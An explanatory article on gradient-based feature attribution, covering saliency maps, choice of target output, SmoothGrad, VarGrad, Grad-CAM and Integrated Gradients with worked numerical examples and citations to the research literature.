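# Gradient-based feature attribution: scoring every input feature instead of selecting a subset

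## Scoring every feature and selecting a few

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring the parts of its input. It treats the model as a function that takes many numbers and returns one or more. For a photograph, the inputs are the colour values of the pixels; for a loan application, they are income, age and the other fields on the form. A *feature* is a unit of the input that receives a score, such as a pixel, an image patch, a word piece or a named field, and its score for one prediction is its *attribution score*. Gradient-based methods compute these scores from derivatives of the model's output. They suit neural networks well because training a network already requires software that computes derivatives.

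The user partly decides what counts as a feature. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which describes an open-source explanation library from Meta, gives the example of a prompt about a lawyer called Dave who lives in Palm Coast, Florida. It treats his name, city, state, occupation and pronoun as five features. "Palm Coast" is kept whole because changing "Palm" alone would produce an unlikely name for a city in Florida.

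### Gradients, maps and subsets

For example, the model f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 outputs 6 − 10 + 1 = −3 when x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5. The *gradient* lists how fast the output changes with each input while the others are held fixed. Here it is (3, −2). Raising x₁ from 2 to 2.1 increases the output to −2.7, and raising x₂ from 5 to 5.1 instead decreases it to −3.2.

Even this model's features can sensibly be scored in two ways. Feature x₁ scores higher by the size of the gradient, but x₂ scores higher by weight times value, since it contributes −10 and x₁ only 6. The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in the feature, while the product measures what the feature added compared with an input of zeros. A linear model has the same gradient at every input, but a neural network's gradient changes from one input to the next, so it describes the network only near the input where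 it is computed.

Classifiers usually compute a *logit* for each class, a raw score that is then converted into a probability. With two classes and a single logit, a logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50 per cent, and a logit of 3 to about 95 per cent. Language models represent each word piece, or token, by a vector of numbers called a *token embedding*. There are no intermediate values between one token and another, so the output has no derivative with respect to the token itself. As Miglani and colleagues explain, the software instead differentiates with respect to the embedding, then combines the results across the vector's entries into one score per token.

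Suppose a toy classifier adds up one weight per word to get the logit for "positive". A website labels a review positive only if the classifier gives that label a probability of at least 95 per cent, which is a logit of about 2.94. One review reads "Slow start but a superb, moving film."

| Word | Score in the full map | In the selected subset? |
|---|---|---|
| slow | −0.8 | no |
| start | 0 | no |
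| but | 0 | no |
| a | 0 | no |
| superb | +2.5 | yes |
| moving | +1.4 | yes |
| film | 0 | no |

The scores add up to a logit of 3.1, or 96 per cent, so the review passes. The middle column is a *full map*, which gives every feature a score, including those that had no effect. The right-hand column is a *selected subset*, which names some features and gives no information about the rest. "Superb" alone reaches only 92 per cent, but "superb" and "moving" together reach a logit of 3.9, so those two words are enough and neither can be removed.

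A reader who sees only the subset will not learn that "slow" counted against the film. *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) proposes a procedure for finding such subsets and shows that, on linear models, it takes the largest contributions until they reach the threshold and never takes a feature that counts against the prediction. This is also why the subset scores higher than the whole review. The subset does guarantee that two words are enough to reach the threshold. In a linear model, adding up the scores in the map gives the same guarantee, but in a neural network it does not, because words interact.

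On easy inputs, scoring every feature and selecting a few give the same explanation. Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020), in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, use a rule-based model that checks for a few words of praise. For the review "The movie was good.", the model's attribution map and its minimal sufficient subset (a sufficient set with no unneeded features) both point to "good". They suspect that such cases have kept people from noticing how far the two kinds of explanation can diverge.

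### Where the two kinds of explanation began

*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) proposed using the local gradient itself as an explanation. At the time, most methods for finding important features gave one answer for a whole data set. The paper's "explanation vector" instead describes a single input, with one entry per feature. For a two-class model, the vector is the gradient of the probability of the positive class. The sign of an entry shows whether a small increase in that feature would raise or lower the probability, and the entry's size shows by how much.

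For their main test, in drug discovery, they trained a probabilistic classifier to predict whether a chemical compound causes mutations in DNA. They described each of 6,512 compounds by counts of 142 molecular substructures, and computed the gradient for each of the 4,512 compounds they had kept out of training. Nine of the ten substructures already known to be harmful showed positive gradients, and all five known to be protective showed negative ones. Epoxides, one of the harmful groups, generally push the prediction towards "mutagenic", but in nearly all the steroids that contained one, the gradient was just below zero. This fits what chemists had known since the 1980s, that steroids resist the effect of epoxides, and a single importance score for the whole data set would have hidden the exception.

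Baehrens and colleagues also computed their vectors for 16-by-16-pixel images of handwritten digits. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) later applied gradients to a deep network trained on 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, and their paper, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, acknowledges the earlier technique. They start with a linear model, in which the size of a pixel's weight shows how much that pixel matters to a class. A deep network is far from linear, so they use its best linear approximation at the given image, whose weights are the gradient. Each colour pixel has three gradient values, one per colour channel, and they keep the largest absolute value. The result, displayed as an image, is a *saliency map*.

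The network had learned from image labels alone, but its maps contained some information about where objects were. In a 2013 object-location contest, the method had an error rate of 46.4 per cent, compared with 29.9 per cent for the winner, which had trained for the task. Simonyan and colleagues warn that a map may highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, so they used a separate segmentation step to recover the rest.

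The other tradition developed in work on text. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) wanted a model to justify each prediction with a *rationale*, a few words from the input that are enough to produce the same prediction. Earlier researchers had asked people to mark rationales and used the marks as extra training data. Lei and colleagues instead trained two networks together without such marks. A generator selects words from the input, and an encoder predicts from the selected words only. The training objective penalises wrong predictions, the number of words selected, and the number of switches between selected and unselected words. The last penalty favours whole phrases. For a beer review with five stars for looks, the rationale is "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". Across the test reviews, the better version of the generator selected 14 per cent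 of the words to explain the appearance rating, and 96.3 per cent of those words were in sentences that annotators had tagged as being about appearance.

In the early work, Baehrens and Simonyan explained existing models, while Lei and colleagues built a new kind of model around the explanation. Carter and colleagues later introduced a procedure that finds subsets for any trained model by masking its input. Gradient methods can also select a subset. Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014), in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, scored every sentence of a film review by its gradient and kept the top fifth. A separate, simpler classifier was almost as accurate on these extracts as on the complete reviews (82.84 against 83.04 per cent), but only 73.20 per cent accurate on randomly chosen sentences. Any full map of scores can be cut down to a list in this way, but the list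 is not guaranteed to be sufficient for the model that produced the scores.

### One backward pass against many removals

Gradient methods compete with two other families. Removal-based methods take features away and record how the output changes. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 methods this way, some of which score each feature while others select a subset. An early example, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covers parts of an image and records the classifier's output. Surrogate methods fit a simple model, usually a linear one, to the large model's behaviour around one input and use its coefficients as scores. The standard one is LIME, from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). Unlike gradient methods, both families work without access to the model's internals, but they need many runs of the model. According to *Towards Unified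 Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025), gradient methods need one or a few forward and backward passes, while the number of runs the other methods need grows at least in proportion to the number of features. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, removing each pixel in turn takes 50,176 runs in addition to the original one, while one backward pass scores every pixel.

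*Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a survey, shows how a single backward pass computes the whole gradient, using the example y = ln(x₁) + x₁x₂ − sin(x₂) at x₁ = 2, x₂ = 5. The forward pass computes the logarithm, the product and the sine, and stores the intermediate results. The backward pass starts with the number 1 at the output and works back to the inputs, multiplying by the derivative of each operation and adding the results where an input feeds more than one operation. The input x₁ feeds the logarithm, whose derivative is 1/2, and the product, whose derivative is 5, so its entry in the gradient is 5.5. The input x₂ feeds the product and the sine, so its entry is 2 − cos(5), or about 1.72. The same backward pass computes both entries, and a function with more inputs would still need only one.

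According to the survey, computing the gradient takes less than six times as much computation as evaluating the function once, and typically two to three times as much, however many inputs there are. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives a slightly higher figure, often four to five times. In the survey's own timings, on a formula from physical chemistry with 50 variables, the backward method took about twice as long as evaluating the formula, while estimating the gradient by changing the variables slightly took nearly 29 times as long as evaluating it. The backward method needs more memory, because the computer has to keep the intermediate results until the backward pass has used them.

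Cheapness is an argument for computing a full map. It is no argument for believing one.

### Coverage, completeness and faithfulness

*Coverage* concerns which features an explanation gives any information about. In the film review the map covers seven words and the subset covers two. (Work on rule-based explanations uses the word differently: in *MAnchors* (2025), coverage measures how large a region of possible inputs a rule applies to.)

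Feature scores are *complete* if they sum to the model's output at the input minus its output at a *baseline*, a reference input that represents the absence of information. Some gradient methods guarantee completeness, but the raw gradient does not. The term is easily confused with coverage, and *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of evaluation methods, uses it more loosely to mean the extent to which an explanation explains the model.

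*Faithfulness* is agreement between the scores and what drives the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people. They also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees, because any explanation simpler than the model must lose something. On their view, agreement with human annotation is evidence only of plausibility. This applies to the 96.3 per cent for beer reviews, because the annotators marked where a review discusses appearance and could not know what the network used. The better reason to trust those rationales is that the encoder receives no other words.

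A set of scores can easily have the first two properties without the third. Dividing the film review's 3.1 equally gives each of the seven words about 0.44. Every word then has a score and, with an empty review as the baseline, the scores add up to the right total, but "slow" appears to have helped the film as much as "superb" did. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that, in general, infinitely many sets of scores fit because there is one prediction and as many unknown scores as features.

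Real gradients can be as misleading as this invented map. In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) computed the size of the gradient at every word of "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" for three networks. In the simplest, a plain recurrent network that reads one word after another, the high scores were all in the second clause, and "I hate the movie" scored close to zero. Yet the network correctly classified the sentence as very negative, and it classified the second clause alone as positive with high confidence. The negative classification must therefore have come from the first clause, despite its low scores. Li and colleagues attribute the misleading scores to the linear approximation, which is too rough for a strongly nonlinear model.

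A relevant feature can score exactly zero, as Baehrens and colleagues pointed out. They describe three clusters of points side by side, with the middle cluster in one class and the outer two in another, so only the horizontal position matters. The model's confidence peaks at the centre of the middle cluster, so the slope there is zero in every direction. The map therefore gives the horizontal position a score of zero, the same as the vertical position, which has no influence. Second derivatives can identify the relevant direction in this case, but they are also zero where the probability is flat across a whole region.

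## Choosing the output and taking its gradient

Software can only differentiate one number at a time, and most networks output many. An image classifier may have 1,000 logits, one per class, and a language model has one for every token in its vocabulary. The user must therefore first choose a *target output*, the number that the scores will explain. The usual choices are a logit, a probability, a log-probability and the difference between two logits. In the Captum library, the target for a given piece of output text is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, but Miglani and colleagues also let users supply their own function, such as the entropy of the model's predictions.

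### Logits, probabilities and differences

The *softmax* function turns logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, so class c gets p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ exp(z_j). Suppose a toy classifier tells cats from dogs using two features, ear pointedness (a) and photograph brightness (b). Its cat logit is 2a + 3b and its dog logit is −a + 3b. At a = 1 and b = 1, the logits are 5 and 2, and the probability of "cat" is 95.3 per cent.

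| Target output | Gradient for ears | Gradient for brightness |
|---|---|---|
| Cat logit | 2 | 3 |
| Cat logit minus dog logit | 3 | 0 |
| Log-probability of "cat" | 0.142 | 0 |
| Probability of "cat" | 0.136 | 0 |

When the target is the cat logit, brightness gets the higher importance score. But brightness raises both logits by the same amount, so a brighter photograph is no more likely to be labeled "cat".

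The probability p, its logarithm and the *log-odds*, log(p / (1 − p)), all rank features the same way at a single input, because their gradients differ only in size. By the chain rule, the gradient of p is p times the gradient of log p, which is in turn 1 − p times the gradient of the log-odds. With two classes, the log-odds is the difference between the logits. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) works through the same algebra for the related problem of scoring training examples. The difference in size can matter because, as the model becomes confident, the factor 1 − p drives the log-probability gradient towards zero, while the log-odds gradient keeps its size. At a probability of 99.9 per cent, the log-probability gradient is a thousandth of the log-odds gradient.

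The rankings can no longer be relied on to agree when a method averages gradients over several inputs, because p changes from one input to the next. Integrated Gradients, for example, averages them between a baseline and the input. Suppose a method averages over two inputs. At the first, p is 0.1 and only feature A affects the log-odds, with a slope of 1. At the second, p is 0.5 and only feature B affects them, also with a slope of 1. The average log-probability gradient is 0.45 for A and 0.25 for B, but the average probability gradient is 0.045 for A and 0.125 for B, so taking the logarithm of the target changes which feature ranks first. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) lists the choice of score, such as a logit or a probability, among five things that users must specify before an attribution for a language model has a definite meaning.

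### Adding the same function to every logit

*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) describes a general problem, of which brightness in the toy classifier is one example. Adding the same function g of the input to every logit leaves every probability unchanged, because the softmax multiplies its numerator and denominator by exp(g), which cancels. However, the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of g, and g can be any function. Subtracting 50b from both logits of the toy classifier doesn't change its predictions for any photograph, but it changes the cat logit's gradient from (2, 3) to (2, −47).

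Adding the same function g of the input to every logit does not change the gradient of the log-probability. This gradient is the gradient of the class's own logit minus the average of all the logits' gradients, weighted by their probabilities. Because the probabilities sum to 1, adding g adds its gradient to both terms, and it cancels in the subtraction.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, altered VGG19, a standard image classifier. They summed its late activations at the upper left corner of the image, multiplied the sum by ten and added the result to every logit. This left the network's predictions unchanged. But in heatmaps produced by Grad-CAM, the hot spot for the "soccer ball" logit moved from the ball to the upper left corner, and the hot spot for the "maze" logit moved to the same corner. The heatmaps for the probabilities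 did not change. Further training would not remove the addition, because the training loss does not depend on it.

A tampered network is weak evidence about ordinary ones, and Srinivas and Fleuret themselves point out that the logit gradients of ordinary networks look surprisingly sensible. They hypothesize that a logit also roughly measures how typical an image is of its class. The gradient would then show what makes the picture a typical cat rather than what separates it from a dog. When they trained networks on small photographs to strengthen or weaken this property, the maps improved or deteriorated accordingly. But a simple penalty on the size of the gradient, with no reference to typical images, also improved the maps, so smoothness alone might explain the effect.

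Srinivas and Fleuret advise against logit gradients but do not claim that loss gradients are reliable. Adding a tiny, rapid oscillation to the loss barely changes its value but can greatly change its gradient. For confident predictions, the loss gradient is also so close to zero that any noise can be larger than it.

The offset can distort attribution scores even without tampering. According to *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026), the raw logits the language model GPT-2 gives its target tokens are around −100, an arbitrary level. Some attribution methods produce scores that sum to the target output, so with a raw logit they mostly divide up this arbitrary number. The paper instead subtracts the average logit over the vocabulary, which cancels any offset shared by all the logits.

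Subtracting a rival token's logit also cancels anything the two logits share, and gives the explanation a clearer meaning. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) take the gradient of the output for the actual next token minus the output for a *foil*, a token the model could have produced instead. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) applies this to a model that wrote "has" where "have" was the alternative. With "have" as the foil, the scores show how each input feature affected the choice between singular and plural, whereas with "had" they would show its effect on tense.

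Papers give conflicting advice on the remaining choices. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, generally favour probabilities, but suggest logits for Grad-CAM, whose gradients can vanish when the model is confident. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found nearly the reverse, with Grad-CAM-type methods doing better on probabilities and integration methods on logits. The algebra is a more reliable guide than either recommendation. Log-odds and logit differences do not change when the same amount is added to every logit, and their gradients lack the factor that makes probability gradients vanish.

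### Sensitivity and contribution

Once the target is chosen, the simplest set of scores is its plain gradient. *Gradient times input* multiplies each entry of the gradient by the value of its feature. The two methods give different scores even for the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂. The derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂, and the derivative with respect to x₂ is x₁. At (2, 3), where the output is 6, the gradient is therefore (3, 2), and gradient times input is (6, 6).

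The plain gradient ranks x₁ first only because x₂ is the larger number. This ranking is correct for *sensitivity*, since raising x₁ by 0.1 adds 0.3 to the output and raising x₂ by 0.1 adds 0.2. Gradient times input is meant to measure *contribution*, and each of its scores is correct on its own, since setting either feature to zero lowers the output from 6 to 0. But the scores sum to 12, twice the output, because the whole output comes from the interaction of the two features and each feature gets full credit for it.

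In general, gradient times input follows the slope at the input in a straight line back to zero, and that line matches the model only if the slope stays the same all the way. Many networks are built from *ReLU* units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. If such a network has no bias terms (constants added at each layer), doubling the input doubles the output, and the scores add up to the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) is therefore slightly too strict in concluding that this happens only for linear models. With bias terms there is a remainder, and a variant of the method, FullGrad, adds the contribution of the biases back in.

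Multiplying by the input also makes the scores depend on how the data is encoded. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) give the example of a black ball on a white background. If black is encoded as 0, every pixel of the ball scores zero, even if the classifier recognised the ball. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks for handwritten digits, one with pixel values from 0 to 1 and one with the same values shifted to between −1 and 0. The second network's biases compensate for the shift, so both networks give the same output for every image. Their gradients are also identical, but their maps of gradient times input differ. For a pixel with a weight of 2, the first encoding gives black a score of 0 and white a score of 2, whereas the second gives black −2 and white 0.

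Smilkov and colleagues also note that multiplying the gradient by the image makes a map look sharper, partly because the image itself is sharp. An edge in the photograph can appear in the map even if the gradient has no edge there.

The plain gradient is still not a measure of importance. In *Is Saliency Really Captured by Gradient?*, Yasin, Hare and Marcu (2024) argue that people too readily equate sensitivity with importance, and report experiments in which gradients missed important features. To measure what a feature added, we have to compare the output with and without it. Gradient times input only approximates that comparison, and it uses zero to represent absence even when zero doesn't make sense.

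### Saturation

The gradient and gradient times input both fail completely when a feature has already had all the effect it can have. For example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays there. At x = 2, both methods give zero, although increasing x from 0 to 2 raised the output by 1.

This is called *saturation*, and it is common in classifiers. Once a network has detected enough fur, more fur may not change the output, and the fur then gets a score of zero. The gradient of a confident probability vanishes because the last step saturates, so switching to the log-odds avoids the problem. Saturation inside the network, as in this example, remains whichever target is used. Integrated Gradients addresses it by adding up the slopes along the way from a baseline to the input, including those between 0 and 1.

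### Why the gradients of deep networks look noisy

A map of the plain gradient for a photograph usually looks grainy, with bright pixels scattered over areas that seem irrelevant. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the gradient fluctuates with tiny changes to the image. They added noise too faint for a person to see and tracked the gradient at one pixel as the image changed gradually from the original to the noisy version. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the gradient at that pixel changed substantially.

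ReLU units explain how this can happen. Each unit either passes a signal on or blocks it, so the network is made of many linear pieces, and the gradient jumps where the pieces meet. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how quickly these jumps accumulate as networks get deeper. They fed single numbers between −2 and 2 into untrained networks with 200 units per layer. Gradients at neighbouring inputs were similar when the network had one hidden layer, but with 24 layers the gradient as a function of the input looked like white noise.

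Balduzzi and colleagues also proved how fast this correlation falls with depth. The gradient is a sum over all paths through the network, and a path counts only if every unit on it is switched on. For two typical inputs, a unit that is on for one has an even chance of being on for the other, so each layer halves the correlation between their gradients. After L layers the correlation is 1/2^L, or about one in 17 million for 24 layers. In residual networks, where connections skip over layers, it can fall much more slowly, roughly as one over the square root of the depth. The proof shows how depth can produce noise, but it covers only untrained networks, and they expect training to reduce the effect. It therefore doesn't establish how much of the noise in a trained classifier comes from depth.

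Researchers disagree about whether the graininess is a defect of the explanation or a fact about the network. Smilkov and colleagues thought it looked like essentially meaningless local variation. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) attribute it to the network's real reliance on very fine detail, sometimes on individual pixels. They trained networks that differed only in how sharply the ReLU units bend, and smoother units produced less fine-grained gradient maps. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) also supports a link to the network. Training a network on inputs altered to mislead it acts like a penalty on the sum of the absolute gradient values, and the resulting maps are sparse instead of noisy. Since changing the network changes the graininess, at least part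 of it comes from the network.

The two views can be reconciled. Take f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.01 sin(1000x₁) + 5x₂. The sine term adds or subtracts at most 0.01, but it makes the slope for x₁ swing between −9 and 11. At x₁ = 0 the gradient is (11, 5), which ranks x₁ first. This ranking is accurate over a distance of about a thousandth but misleading over any distance a person would care about.

### SmoothGrad and VarGrad

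*SmoothGrad*, the method that Smilkov and colleagues propose, averages the gradient over a small neighbourhood of the input:

1. Choose a noise level σ and a number of copies n.
2. Make n copies of the input and add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature.
3. Compute the gradient of the target output for each copy.
4. Average the n gradients, feature by feature.

Smilkov and colleagues recommend a σ of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of input values, or about 25 to 51 for pixels from 0 to 255. They saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still uses similar settings, with 5 to 20 per cent and about 50 copies. However, Smilkov and colleagues chose their settings by looking at the maps, and a clean-looking map is evidence that an attribution is plausible, not that it is faithful. The best noise level also varied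 from image to image.

For the rippled function, the average gradient is (1, 5), the same as it would be without the ripple. With fifty copies, the estimate of the first number is typically off by about 1 because the individual slopes vary so widely.

Sarpong and Commey explain that SmoothGrad's average gradient is exactly the gradient of a different model, whose output at each point is the original model's average output under the noise. (This no longer holds if the user averages absolute values.) Mehrpanah and colleagues see a drawback in this, because the map explains the smoothed model rather than the network in use, and more smoothing widens what they call the "explanation gap" between the two. Smoothing also does little about saturation. In the example with f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 moves only about 2 per cent of the copies below x = 1,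 where the slope is 1. The average gradient is therefore about 0.02, even though the feature accounts for the entire output.

*VarGrad* makes the same noisy copies, with the same two settings, but computes the variance of the gradients instead of their mean. *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) writes this variance as the mean of the squared gradients minus the square of the mean gradient. For the rippled function, the result is (50, 0). The second feature has a much larger steady effect but scores zero because its slope never changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) cites a theoretical analysis that likewise finds that VarGrad reflects the model's higher derivatives and is independent of the gradient itself. VarGrad shows where the gradient is unstable, which is useful alongside a SmoothGrad map but easy to mistake for a substitute.

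### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* avoids pixel-level noise by not computing gradients for pixels at all. It is designed for convolutional networks, which process an image through layers of *channels*. Each channel is a grid of numbers that shows where in the image the network detected some pattern. Later layers detect more complex patterns on coarser grids. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use the last convolutional layer, as the best compromise between meaningful patterns and knowledge of where they are. The method then has five steps:

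1. Run the network on the image and store the channels of that layer.
2. Compute the gradient of the class's logit with respect to every cell of every channel.
3. Average the gradient over each channel's cells. The result is the channel's weight.
4. Multiply each channel by its weight, add the channels together and replace negative totals with zero.
5. Enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the image by interpolation.

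Suppose the layer has two channels on a 2 by 2 grid. The first has a weight of 0.5 and an activation of 4 in the top left cell. The second has a weight of −1 and an activation of 2 in the bottom right cell. All other activations are zero. The weighted sum is 2 in the top left and −2 in the bottom right. The fourth step sets the −2 to zero, so the bottom right cell, which counted against the class, looks the same as the two empty ones. Selvaraju and colleagues remove negative values because those cells probably belong to other objects in the picture, and keeping them made the method worse at locating the right one.

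For a photograph of a cat and a dog, their map for "cat" covers the cat and their map for "dog" covers the dog, whereas the pixel-level methods they compared it with gave nearly the same picture for both. The method also takes little compute, because the backward pass can stop at the last convolutional layer. But the heatmap is coarse, so it shows where the cat is but not that its stripes led the network to choose "tiger cat". Lerma and Lucas make the related point that locating an object does not necessarily explain the network's output.

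The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes that the heatmap has only the resolution of the chosen layer. This resolution was 14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, and it is 7 by 7 in a network that shrinks a 224 by 224 pixel image by a factor of 32. In the latter case, the method computes 49 scores and interpolates them to fill in all 50,176 pixels, about a thousand per score. The smooth transitions between neighbouring pixels come from this interpolation and contain no information about the network, even though the result looks like a full map.

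The averaging in the third step can also lose evidence. If a channel's gradient is +1 in the one cell where the channel is active, −1 in another and zero in the rest, its weight is zero, and the channel disappears from the map even though its active cell supported the class. Sarpong and Commey describe a variant, HiResCAM, that avoids this by multiplying each cell by its own gradient, but its map is less smooth.

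The table gives costs in backward passes, for n noisy copies of the input.

| Method | What it computes | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Change in the target output per small change in each feature | 1 | Noisy in deep networks; zero for saturated features; measures sensitivity, not contribution |
| Gradient times input | Gradient multiplied by the feature's value | 1 | Zero for any feature encoded as 0; depends on the encoding; can count interactions twice; zero for saturated features |
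| SmoothGrad | Average gradient over noisy copies | n, often 50 | Describes a smoothed model; depends on the noise level; misses saturation beyond the reach of the noise |
| VarGrad | Variance of the gradient over noisy copies | n, often 50 | Zero for a feature with a steady effect, however strong; gives no direction |
| Grad-CAM | Positive part of a weighted sum of the last convolutional channels | 1, partial | Coarse grid; drops evidence against the class; averaging can cancel a relevant channel |

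## Integrating gradients from a baseline

Gradient times input estimates a feature's whole contribution from the slope at a single point. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed averaging the slope over the whole way from a baseline to the input. Their method, *Integrated Gradients*, starts with a baseline x′ that the user chooses, such as a black image. It then moves in a straight line from x′ to the input x, so that every feature covers the same fraction of its distance at the same time. At a fraction α of the way, the point is x′ + α(x − x′). The score of feature i is

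IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

or, in words, the feature's total change times its average slope along the line.

The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is saturated at x = 2. Between a baseline of 0 and x = 2, its slope is 1 on the first half of the interval and 0 on the second. The average slope is 0.5 and the input changes by 2, so the feature's score is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which equals the change in the function's output.

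For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at (2, 3), with a baseline of zero, the line passes through the points (2α, 3α). The slope for x₁ equals x₂, which rises from 0 to 3 and averages 1.5, so x₁ scores 2 × 1.5 = 3. The slope for x₂ equals x₁, which averages 1, so x₂ also scores 3. The scores add up to the output of 6. Gradient times input gave (6, 6) because it used the slopes at the end of the line, where both are largest.

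### Why the scores add up

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let g(α) be the model's output at a fraction α of the way, so that g(0) = f(x′) and g(1) = f(x). As α increases, feature i changes at the constant rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ. By the chain rule,

g′(α) = Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)).

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0) on the left, which equals f(x) − f(x′). Each term on the right becomes the score of one feature, so the scores sum to f(x) − f(x′).

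The same proof works for a curved path if we replace the constant xᵢ − x′ᵢ with each feature's varying rate of change along the path. Each path from the baseline to the input therefore defines a complete attribution method, called a *path method*. Integrated Gradients is the path method that uses a straight line.

The proof needs the gradient to exist at almost every point of the path. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, show how this can fail with the function max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1) and a baseline of zero. The function has a kink wherever the two features are equal, which is true at every point of this path. Software still returns a slope there, but its value depends on how the programmer wrote the function. If max is written as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, and the software sets the slope of a ReLU at zero to 0, x₂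 gets all the attribution. If a smooth curve replaces the ReLU, each feature gets half, however closely the curve follows the ReLU.

### Checking the number of steps

In practice, software approximates the integral by dividing the line into m equal steps, computing one gradient per step and averaging them. Sundararajan and colleagues compute the gradient at the end of each step. For the product x₁x₂ and four steps, α takes the values 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, which average 0.625 instead of 0.5. Each score is then 3.75, and the two scores add up to 7.5 instead of 6. Computing the gradients at the middle of each step gives exactly 3 for each feature.

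Developers can therefore check whether they have used enough steps by comparing the sum of the scores with f(x) − f(x′), and Sundararajan and colleagues recommend always doing so. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximate the integral to within 5 per cent, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network. For the product, taking gradients at the end of each step gives a relative error of exactly 1/m, so the scores sum to 6.3 with 20 steps and 6.02 with 300. Midpoints are exact here only because the slopes change at a constant rate along the line.

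Errors in individual scores can cancel in the sum, so the check doesn't detect them. For example, the function x₁² − x₂² at (1, 1), with a baseline of zero, has exact scores of 1 and −1. Using four steps and taking the gradient at the end of each gives 1.25 and −1.25, which still add up to the correct total of 0. Doubling the number of steps changes the scores to 1.125 and −1.125, so comparing the two runs reveals the error.

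### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues wanted a case for their method that did not rest on experiments. When a test of an attribution method goes badly, the cause may be the model, the method or the unnatural inputs that the test creates, and they found no test that could separate the three. They instead listed properties that a good method should have:

- *Sensitivity*: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature only, and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score.
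- *Implementation invariance*: two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores.
- *Completeness*: the scores sum to f(x) − f(x′).
- *Linearity*: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- *Dummy*: a feature that never affects the output scores zero.
- *Symmetry preservation*: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores.

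The plain gradient fails sensitivity at a saturated point. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation avoid this failure by passing finite differences instead of derivatives back through the network. But the chain rule does not hold for finite differences, so these methods can give different scores to networks that compute the same function. For example, ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)) are equal for every input. At (3, 1), Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks, while DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation each score the two networks differently.

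Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that only their method satisfies all the axioms, based on two claims that turned out to be false. The first was that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. The second was that only the straight path preserves symmetry.

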